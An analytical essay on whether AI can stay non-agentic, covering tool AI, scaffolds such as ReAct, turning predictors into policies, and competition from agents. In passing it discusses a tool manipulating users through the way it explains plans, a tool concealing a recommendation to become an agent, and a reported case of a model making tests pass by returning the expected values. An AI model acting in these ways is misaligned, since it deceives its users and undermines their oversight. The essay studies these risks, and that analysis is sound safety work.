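# Can an AI system be kept non-agentic by its architecture, or only by training and rules of use?

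## Agents, predictors and the three kinds of limit

Non-agentic AI is artificial intelligence that explains, predicts or answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. AI safety researchers have proposed such systems since at least 2012, under names such as tool AI, oracle AI and Scientist AI. Most of them worry about capable systems that do pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual argument that self-preservation and power help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to seek both. This argument would not apply to a system without goals, which people could still use to make forecasts, generate hypotheses and check the plans of other AI systems.

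The idea is difficult because little separates a prediction from an action. Suppose a sales manager asks a language model, "Which email would persuade this client to renew?" The model returns a draft, and she changes a line and decides whether to send it. A programmer then writes ten lines of code that put the same question to the same model each morning and mail the reply straight to the client. The model's weights are identical in both cases, but the program sends messages to change what the client does, which looks a good deal like the behaviour the proposals set out to avoid.

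A *predictor* is a model that returns probabilities or likely continuations, and whose developers judge it by its accuracy. Given a draft email, it might return 0.3 as the chance that the client renews. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action, such as "write again if the client has not replied in three days". A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a sales email, it continues the email as some salesperson might. Chatbots have usually also gone through *post-training*, in which developers train the model on examples of instructions and good replies, then reward outputs that score well with raters or automatic checks. Post-training is why a chatbot answers the manager's question instead of continuing it. The ten lines of code are a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that feeds inputs to a model, carries out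 its outputs and repeats.

The field has no settled term for the software around a model, but three works from 2026 all locate the agent in the combination of the two. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), call this software a harness and define the model as the language model itself, with no memory across calls and no ability to act on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the code that gives access to tools. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), writes the agent at time *t* as *A*ₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's numerical parameters and Σ is the scaffold, and treats the resulting policy as a joint product of the two.

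### What counts as an agent

LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) names them.

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
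- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred outcomes.
- *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. The authors think removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk.

Goal-directedness is the least obvious of these, and the authors tie it to an arbitrary choice. They argue that a classifier that learns by maximising the likelihood of its data has no preference between the classes, because its objective follows from making observations. It would have a preference if its designers gave one class double weight. By the same reasoning, a model that forecasts renewals has no preference about whether the client renews.

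The ten-line program raises the affordances, since it can send mail, and the goal-directedness, since the question in the code sets an aim, but it leaves the intelligence unchanged. This is awkward for LawZero's aim of pursuing intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness, because outside code can put back what the design leaves out. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that an ordinary language model, though not goal-directed as a predictor of human text, "can easily be given goal-directedness" through a scaffold, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), adds that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of what it values to pursue it. A bare model has no memory between calls, but a text file with the words "get this client to renew",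 which the code pastes into every call, would seem to make up for that.

A different approach looks for agency in how a system responds to change. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test: a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions came to have different effects on the world. Their smallest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese lies on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese by going right is

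*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

against 0.30 for going left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. That adaptation marks the mouse as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly also produces an "optimal" result, but the rock will not adapt to a wider pipe.

If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it as before, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy no longer changes after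 training. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat does qualify under the textbook definition, which counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent. They prefer to treat "agentic" as a spectrum, with a system counting as more agentic when it needs less supervision or when a language model decides what the program does next.

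*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, takes the broadest view of agency. It accepts that high cognitive capability can in theory be separated from agency, but adds that a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, whose actions are the text it puts out. It only has less control and a narrower channel than a robot would have. The world's persistence matters because the model's draft affects what the manager sends, which affects what the client replies and, in turn, what the manager asks the model tomorrow.

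The same chatbot counts as an agent under some of these accounts and not under others. One example is a post-trained chatbot with fixed parameters and no tools, which can be compared with the program that mails its answers.

| Account of agency | The chatbot in a chat window | The program that mails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three components | Weakly agentic: it can only display text, though post-training may have given it goals | More agentic: it can send mail, and the code supplies a goal |
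| Adaptation to changed consequences | Generally not an agent by itself; an agent together with its training process | An agent if news about the client can reach the model and change the email |
| Text as action | An agent with little control | An agent with more control |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds another criterion, that a system without a loop of action and feedback is not an agent. Under this criterion, a chatbot that answers one question and stops would not be an agent, which directly contradicts Genewein and colleagues.

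The causal verdict is less firm than the table suggests, because a language model with frozen parameters can still respond to new information in its prompt. If the manager adds that the client now dislikes flattery, the model writes a different draft even though its parameters are unchanged. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the causal definition, counts this as "contextual" adaptation, the lowest of its three grades. It gives the thermostat no grade for adaptation. A frozen chatbot therefore has some agency on that paper's scale, but generally none on Kenton and colleagues' reading of a frozen policy.

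An accurate predictor's answer also changes when the client changes, but that alone hardly makes it an agent, since a weather forecast changes with the weather too. The predictor's answer depends on a fact about the world, which is what the *email* would do to the client. It need not depend on what the *answer* will do. In the chat window these are separate, because the manager stands between the model and the client. In the ten-line program the answer is the email, so the sensitivity to facts about the client that made the model accurate becomes sensitivity to the consequences of its own output, without any retraining.

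For this report's question, the most useful definition keeps the causal idea but treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is agentic to the extent that training, the model's own computation or the code around it selects outputs for the outcomes they bring about. It is non-agentic when none of these selects outputs in this way.

### The model and the system built on it

A non-agentic model can be part of an agentic system, so whether the model is non-agentic and whether the system built on it is non-agentic are separate questions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a predictor that honestly predicts what agents do from an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes, and their safety argument covers only the predictor. They state in the abstract that the guarantees do not preclude using it as part of an agentic system. In their design, any agency that a task requires is in explicit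 scaffold code, which people can audit and which the predictor checks for likely harm.

In the email case, a predictor that returns nothing except probabilities is enough to build the agent. Let *Q*(renews | *e*) be its estimate that the client renews after receiving email *e*. The program collects some candidate drafts and sends

*e*\* = arg max *Q*(renews | *e*),

that is, the draft with the highest estimate. If three drafts score 0.12, 0.31 and 0.19, the client receives the one that scored 0.31. The predictor may be entirely indifferent to renewals. The selection for outcomes happens in one line of code outside it.

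Kenton and colleagues analyse a close relative of this program, the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning. A critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and its objective is to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the actual reward. An actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. A modeller who draws the critic as the only decision-maker will conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues consider this wrong, because the system as a whole is trying to do so. When they redraw actor and critic as a single unit, the analysis reveals the incentive. The example is not a perfect match, because their method also labels the critic an agent, with accuracy as its goal. They also warn that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. Still, the example shows how an analysis of only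 the predicting part can miss what the whole system does.

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of ideal agents. They argue that training an increasingly universal predictor and adding explicit planning and decision-making around it would, in principle, produce a general agent. They leave open how closely current scaffolds approach this ideal.

A system can also be much less agentic than the model inside it. A model that has picked up goals in post-training would be agentic to some degree, but it can't do much inside a program that reads only a yes or a no from it and discards the rest.

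Wiedmann and colleagues have some evidence on how far the model alone determines a system's behaviour, though they measured task success and not goal-directedness. They ran a coding agent on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics, varied its instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time budget and underlying model, and collected 18,240 records of its runs. The information in the agent's instructions affected the outcome more than the size of the model did, and about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) addresses the same question for safety. Many safety tests put questions to a bare model and draw conclusions about agents built on it, an inference the paper calls "scaffold-generalization". The two settings differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing,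 and any of these differences can make the inference fail. The authors concede that their evidence against the inference is preliminary and that the question remains open.

### Limits on the model and limits around it

Proposals for non-agentic AI rely on different kinds of limit. An *architectural limit* comes from the structure of the model or the software and holds whatever the model outputs. The email program has such a limit if its code has no means of sending mail, because it then cannot email the client, whatever the model writes.

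A *training-based limit* depends on what training did or did not teach. A guide dog can chase a cat but usually does not, because a trainer taught it to stay. Post-training can likewise teach a model to refuse requests for manipulative emails. LawZero instead relies on what training does not teach. Its training process is meant never to use the downstream effects of a prediction as a signal, a property that Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance. The aim is to give the model no occasion to learn which answers lead to which results.

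A *deployment limit* restricts a model after it has been built, through access, permissions, contracts, human approval or law. It leaves the model itself unchanged. Examples include a requirement that a manager approve every email before it is sent, and a provider's contract that forbids automated mailing.

The three kinds of limit sometimes overlap. If the software cannot send anything until the manager clicks a button, her approval is a deployment limit and the code that waits for the click is an architectural one. Designs also combine the kinds. Scientist AI has a training rule, and its component that generates ideas may act only with the approval of a separate estimator. LawZero also expects to restrict who can use the system.

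Some evidence suggests that structural changes can alter an agent's behaviour when instructions do not. Wiedmann and colleagues tried several prompts asking their agent to verify its answer, the strongest of which instructed it not to submit without convincing evidence. These prompts had little effect on how it verified, but adding a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. Because the tool gave the agent a new option without preventing any action, the result is at best indirect support for architectural limits.

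The proposals differ in what they limit (the form of the output, the goals that training might instil, or the actions within reach), what enforces the limit, and whether the limit survives when someone else builds a new scaffold around the model. The manager's approval does not survive once a colleague with access to the same model writes a program without the button. A trained refusal stays in the model, but the colleague may get around it by asking for probabilities instead of drafts. The limit on a predictor that can return only a number is the most durable, because every scaffold will receive only a number. But numbers are enough for the program to choose an email, so the resulting system can still be an agent even if the limit survives every new scaffold.

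## The 2012 proposal to build tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal draws the line between choosing an output and acting on it, which is the point where the email program becomes an agent. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit (later renamed MIRI) that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute hoped to design an agent whose goals would be safe for humanity. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the Institute had simply assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent.

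Karnofsky's model for tool AI, his alternative to agents, was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve. Karnofsky's claim is about the whole system, including the display, and not only the part that searches for routes.

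In this part of his critique, which the forum LessWrong also carried separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. They share the first, which is to find the best action:

*a*\* = arg max *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)).

Here *f* predicts the outcome of action *a* from a fixed data set *D*, and *U* scores that outcome according to what the user asked for. An agent then executes *a*\*, while a tool displays it, together with the outcomes it would probably cause along the way and the other actions that scored well. A programmer could turn the email program into a tool by changing its second step from "send" to "show".

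The reverse change is just as easy. The lack of an "execute" step is an architectural limit on one particular program, and the user's freedom to ignore the advice is a deployment limit. Neither applies once someone else writes a different second step for the same search. Karnofsky relied on this when he argued that wherever programmers can isolate the first step, they can set the second to either version. He accepted that some people might launch agents to gain power, and thought security measures should be used to stop them. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a more ordinary route from tool to agent, which was to write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

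### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, thought the display step was much harder than it sounded. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) provides most of an argument that a powerful search for plans is dangerous even if a human carries out the plan. The argument can be set out in four premises.

1. A very capable tool is most useful where it finds plans that people could not have found.
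2. People often cannot check such plans for themselves.
3. Some high-scoring plans have harmful effects that the score leaves out.
4. A user who follows such a plan without understanding it causes the same harm as an agent would.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improves on human solutions to problems of this kind has to do original research and write its own code, which is much more than looking up a route. He supports the second premise by imagining a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could not verify for themselves that the protein folds as the tool predicts. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post stated the conclusion more plainly,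 saying that driving directions are probably fine, but that someone who follows big, complicated directions without understanding them could take over the world unknowingly.

The second premise fails for many useful questions, though it holds for some, because a driver can look at a route and a computer can check a formal proof that took years to find. A tool is therefore safer when its answers can be checked, and least safe for long plans that involve many people.

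Showing plans to a user instead of carrying them out has some value. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagines an AI that is told to prevent human suffering and ranks "kill all humans" above "cure all diseases". An agent would carry out the first plan, whereas the user of a tool would read both and choose the second. But Armstrong doubts that the list would be so easy to read. A realistic plan would have steps such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so the user would depend on the AI's own summary of where those steps lead. Yudkowsky wrote that he had made little progress on saying precisely what human approval gains in such a case.

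### Accurate advice and effective advice

A designer might respond by requiring the tool to explain its plans in a way people understand. The tool then has to choose among explanations, and a bad criterion can make it manipulative. If the criterion is a good end result, Yudkowsky argues, the tool may choose a false statement because it leads the user to the right action. Armstrong considers judging a summary by whether people in the future will agree it was good. A plan that rewires their minds until they agree would score very well.

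These failures have a common cause, which is that the program scores a message by what happens after it displays the message. Karnofsky's tool scores a plan by what happens if someone carries it out. The two rules are

*a*\* = arg max E[*U* | the user does *a*]

and

*m*\* = arg max E[*U* | the program displays *m*].

Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.9 and plan B with probability 0.5, but the user would accept an honest description of A with probability 0.2 and of B with probability 0.9. The first rule ranks A higher, at 0.9 against 0.5. The second ranks B higher, at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 against 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a misleading description of A would raise its probability of acceptance to 0.95, A with that description would score 0.855 under the second rule and rank first. The misleading description would not change A's score under the first rule, which does not depend on whether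 the user would accept the plan.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes this distinction part of a broader argument against assuming that advanced AI will be an agent. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that perform tasks for people, including developing new services. Language translation is one of his examples of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. Agents would be one class of product among others, not what drives progress. He grants that optimising advice for results favours manipulating the client's decisions, but denies that this follows when the system optimises for results conditional on the client's actions.

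I think Drexler is right about the logic, but the distinction protects users only if developers build systems that follow the first rule and keep to it. If the score *U* includes how the user will react to seeing the plan, the system is following the second rule again. Post-training that rewards answers because raters like them also pushes a system towards the second rule. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

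### The AI as a resource in its own plans

A tool that never misleads anyone could still recommend that its user turn it into an agent. Armstrong made this argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) and called it somewhat weaker than a related earlier argument about AI systems with limited aims.

1. A user asks the tool for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with the resources she has.
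2. The best plans use those resources most effectively.
3. One of her resources is the AI, which is unusually effective at many tasks.
4. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to let the AI pursue it as an agent.

This plan's advantage grows with the AI's intelligence. The plan also need not appear on the screen in those words. It might have the user copy the AI's software into an agent design, or lead her to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would indirectly make the tool an agent.

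This could happen in a case as ordinary as the sales manager's. Suppose she has ten hours to persuade 200 clients to renew, and checking a draft takes her six minutes. If she checks every email, she reaches 100 clients. If the ten-line program writes and sends the emails without her, it reaches all 200, and she can spend the ten hours on the most difficult cases. As long as unchecked emails work nearly as well, a tool that scores plans by expected renewals will correctly rank using the program first.

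This can happen even if the tool has no desires, despite Armstrong's title, because it follows from an honest comparison of plans. But the tool must search over plans of every kind, including plans that use the AI itself. Google Maps searches over roads and will never suggest that the driver give it control of the car. One commenter objected along these lines that someone who asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get directions to Timbuktu. Another argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create agents that carry on. Someone pointed out in reply that "suggest a plan and stop" still allows the tool to suggest a plan that turns it into an agent.

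Armstrong also claims that the tool might hide this part of its plan. That claim requires the message rule, or some other preference about what the user does next, and the four premises above do not include one. Without such a preference, the manager can read the recommendation and refuse it. If she refuses, she loses 100 emails, so the tool's good advice gives her a reason to remove the limit.

### Tasks that take weeks

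Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that ability at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are more or less the same thing. A long project in a complicated world meets unforeseen obstacles, and a system will rarely finish it unless it finds a way round each one and returns to the same target. Soares calls this pattern "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings or inner states. He adds that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.

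The argument applies most directly to a system that carries out the project. If a tool only writes the plan, the person can be the one who persists, returning with each new obstacle to ask for a revised plan. The person and the tool together behave as though they want the outcome, but the person chose it and can drop it.

This division of labour works less well when answering the question is itself a long task. In Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example, the tool would have to try approaches, write programs and try again when they fail, perhaps for weeks, before it had anything to display. By Soares's reasoning, it would have to keep pursuing a target throughout. The target could still be narrow, such as a correct algorithm for the cube, and the search could take place entirely inside a computer. So the argument makes it hard to see how a very capable tool could search without any goal-directedness,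 but it does not show that the tool would choose its answer for the effect on the reader.

Systems have become better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, for a model to complete it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

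There is much less evidence that "wanting" has grown at the same rate. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally made code pass its tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. This behavior fits Soares's point that a system can pursue a different target from the one its users intended. But one would also expect it from training that rewards passed tests, and it is weak evidence about whether the model would keep pursuing a target through weeks of obstacles.

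### Competition from agents

Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. Yudkowsky disputed this description of software. He argued that people notice the programs that show them suggestions and overlook the much larger amount of code that acts without approval. For example, a car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and a computer reallocates memory without the user's.

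In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen developed the point into a prediction that agents will outperform tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument rests partly on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. For example, a program might take an hour to prepare a decision that a person takes another hour to approve. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, of which the person's time is 91%, and no further speedup of the program can bring the total below an hour.

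Gwern also argues that the person's contribution shrinks as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, he says, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

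Gwern's argument about intelligence starts with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose only to communicate and so can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data and a long enough horizon to learn when acting is unhelpful. Gwern then argues that agents should be strictly better, because a system that chooses which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn faster than one that accepts whatever it is given. For instance, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can sometimes finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need.

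This argument counts too many things as agency. Gwern's examples include attention, which lets a neural network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. A network that uses attention to predict text selects what to process, but it need not select its predictions for their effects on the world. Most of the gains he lists are available to a tool. Running experiments is the clearest exception, though Karnofsky suggested that a tool could recommend which data to collect and leave the collecting to people. That is slower, so the objection from Amdahl's law still applies, and the case against tools is mainly about speed and cost.

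Drexler expects less pressure than Gwern does, because he thinks competition gives little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI systems and that human oversight adds value to design work rather than impeding it. The two views are partly compatible, since a firm could let software choose each trade in microseconds while its directors decide which markets to enter. But Karnofsky's tool leaves every action to a person, and Drexler's argument does not show that this stricter arrangement would survive competition.

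Companies' announcements in 2025 support Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?* collects several of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", xAI presented its Grok 3 model in similar terms, and Google announced agents that learn a task after a user has shown it to them once. The website that published the piece campaigns against the development of superhuman AI and chose its examples to make a point, but the announcements are the companies' own. METR's figures for 2026 suggest that developers kept improving their models' ability to work alone.

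Announcements and capability measurements do not show that customers abandoned tools, because they do not measure sales. Companies also kept offering chatbots that display an answer and leave the decision to the reader, often using the same models that power their agents. Karnofsky was right that developers can set the second step to either "display" or "execute", but he seems to have underestimated how strongly they would want to choose "execute".

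That preference doesn't show whether a very capable tool is feasible, because companies could prefer agents for the labour they save even if an equally intelligent tool were possible. Karnofsky himself became more doubtful on technical grounds. He announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his views on AI risk had shifted, and he gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, and his proposal that tools explain their plans had depended on being able to see this. He still thought the approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

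## Turning a language model into an agent without retraining it

Reinforcement learning was one of Karnofsky's reasons for doubting tool AI, but language models turned out to be able to act without it. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran PaLM-540B, a Google model trained only to predict text, in a loop with a short program that carried out the commands the model wrote. With no change to its weights, the model looked up facts, did chores in a simulated house and chose products in a simulated shop.

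### The ReAct loop

The program keeps a running text, called the context, which holds everything the model has observed and done so far:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

An ordinary policy picks its next action from a fixed set *A*, such as the moves that a game allows. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. Any text that is not a command counts as a "thought". A thought has no effect on the environment, but it stays in the context and can influence what the model writes later.

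For factual questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, *A* contains three commands. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, *lookup* finds the next sentence that contains a given phrase, and *finish* submits an answer.

1. The program sends the model a few worked examples, each a person's written record of thoughts, commands and results, followed by the new question.
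2. The model continues the text with a thought, for instance that it should first find out who directed the film.
3. It then writes a command to search for the film.
4. The program runs the search and adds the result to the context.
5. The program sends the longer text back to the model, which writes its next thought. The loop ends when the model writes *finish* or runs out of steps.

The prompts contained one to six worked examples, depending on the task. The table gives the share of tasks each method completed correctly.

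| Task | ReAct | Same model, commands without thoughts | Systems trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 27.4% | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| FEVER (checking a claim) | 60.9% | 58.9% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld (chores in a text game) | 71% | 45% | 37% |
| WebShop (buying a product to order) | 40.0% | 30.1% | 29.1% and 28.7% |

The ALFWorld figures are from each method's best trial. Across six versions of the prompt, ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst result, 48%, beat BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of chore. On WebShop, a system trained to imitate 1,012 human shopping sessions scored 29.1%, and one that also had reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions scored 28.7%. Human experts scored 59.6%.

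The loop did far worse than trained systems on the two Wikipedia tasks. On HotpotQA, PaLM scored slightly higher, at 29.4%, when it reasoned step by step without searching. The model often failed by repeating the same thought and command. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could disrupt the method. Even if this explanation is right, a couple of examples were enough to make a text predictor act, though perhaps only on tasks much like those examples.

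ReAct's code supplies the memory and the affordances, but unlike the email program that sends the highest-scoring draft, it doesn't compare outcomes. The model continues a record of a person pursuing a goal, and in the likely continuation the person keeps pursuing it. The selection for outcomes therefore happens inside the model, as part of predicting what such a person would do next.

Yao and colleagues confined their program to Wikipedia and WebShop, where the model could not edit articles or make real purchases. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, brought this kind of loop to the public without that restriction. A user typed in a goal, and the program called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, giving it access to web searches and files. By default, the program waited for the user to approve each command, but a "continuous" setting removed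 that step. GPT-4 had gone through post-training, so Auto-GPT is weaker evidence than ReAct about what a pure predictor can do.

### From any predictor to a policy

ReAct needs a model that writes text, but a predictor that returns only probabilities is enough to run a long task as well as to choose a single email. Let

*P*(goal | *h*, do(*a*))

be its estimate that the goal comes about, given the history *h*, if the program takes action *a*. The notation do(*a*) comes from the theory of causal inference and marks an action that someone sets from outside, as opposed to one that an observer merely sees happen. At each step the scaffold collects *k* candidate actions, obtains an estimate for each and executes

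*a*ₜ = arg max *P*(goal | *h*ₜ, do(*a*)).

It adds the action and its result to the history and repeats the procedure *T* times.

Suppose the sales manager wants a client to renew within 20 working days. Each morning a text generator proposes ten options, such as a phone call, a discount, a summary of last year's savings or no contact that day, and the predictor scores each one. On the first day the summary scores highest, at 0.41, and the program sends it. The client replies with a question about the price. The program adds the reply to the history, and on the second day the discount's score rises from 0.30 to 0.48. After 20 days the predictor has answered 200 questions, all of them forecasts that a cautious analyst might also have requested. Because the program chooses one day at a time, it never has to search the 10²⁰ possible sequences of options.

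The construction has two weaknesses, both of which come from the predictor's training data. Suppose salespeople withhold a discount only from clients who have said by phone that they are happy, and the records omit the calls. Of the clients who received no discount, 80% renewed. If the program withholds the discount from a client it knows nothing about, the true chance of renewal might be 40%, but a predictor that matches the records will return 80%. It has estimated the renewal rate when salespeople *choose* to withhold the discount, not the rate under the intervention do(*a*), where the program withholds it without knowing whether the client is happy. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the resulting errors auto-suggestive delusions, because a model that generates actions can treat its own action as evidence of a hidden fact, in this case that the client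 is happy.

The other weakness is that every estimate assumes something about what happens afterwards. Suppose an immediate discount leads to renewal with probability 0.5. A meeting leads to renewal with probability 0.9 if a tailored proposal follows, and 0.2 otherwise. If salespeople in the records followed up with a proposal only one time in five, the predictor's estimate for the meeting is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

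The program offers the discount, but if it had arranged the meeting, it would have chosen the proposal the next day and reached 0.9. The same paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence. The predictor correctly predicts that the action is usually followed by a bad outcome, even though the best policy would take it.

Choosing the highest estimate each day therefore need not be optimal, but by a standard result in reinforcement learning, the program will do at least as well on average as the salespeople in the records if the estimates are accurate and the candidates include what those salespeople would have done. A programmer can improve on this without changing the model by having the program score pairs of actions. This takes 100 queries a day instead of ten, and the program finds the meeting and the proposal together. Retraining the predictor on the program's own logs would also help,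 but it would change the model.

### Capable agents contain a predictor

It is also possible to go from an agent to a predictor. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal how its environment works. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the probability that the best possible agent would. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and *P̂* the estimate that their algorithm extracts. For *n* > 1,

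|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If *P* = 0.5 and a perfect agent can handle goals with *n* = 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.10. For an agent half as reliable, the bound is 0.14, but it falls to 0.07 if that agent can handle goals with 201 sub-goals. An agent that is competent over long horizons must therefore have accurate knowledge of its environment, even if it often fails.

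The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and records which branch it starts on. A competent agent starts on the branch that is more likely to succeed, so each choice shows which of two probabilities is larger, and with enough comparisons the algorithm can estimate the probabilities themselves. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, it recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

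The proof covers only environments that the agent fully observes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is an attempt to remove this restriction. The proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a predictive model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also excludes agents that aim only at the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

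The theorem implies that predictors and agents cannot be told apart by what they know. A general agent that succeeds over long horizons must already encode much of what a good predictor encodes, and a good predictor lacks only the agent loop. They differ in whether anything selects their outputs based on the results those outputs would produce.

### A chess classifier that plays chess

Raymond Douglas, an AI safety researcher, used a chess example to argue that even this line is blurred. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. Douglas replied that he could easily train a classifier that only grades chess moves by quality. If someone plays the highest-graded move, the classifier becomes a chess player. The model is the same, but people now read its outputs as moves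 instead of classifications.

In a position with 30 legal moves, the program grades all 30 and picks the one with the highest grade. A good move is defined as one that helps to win, but the classifier can grade moves accurately without aiming to win. If the programmer changes "max" to "min", the program uses the same classifier to pick the worst move it can find. A model trained by reinforcement learning to win has that aim in its weights, so a programmer can't reverse it by editing one word of code.

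This is close to a reply Douglas received, that training matters more than labels. One can rank training methods by how strongly they select for effects on the world. The top method would train a system that takes many actions a second for years, with a company's share price as its reward. Reinforcement learning for current language models ranks well below that because its tasks are shorter and less closely connected to the outside world. The lowest-ranked methods judge an output directly, for instance by whether a grade matches the correct one, and ignore its effects. A loop can still turn a model trained this way into an agent, but the owner can choose to leave the loop out.

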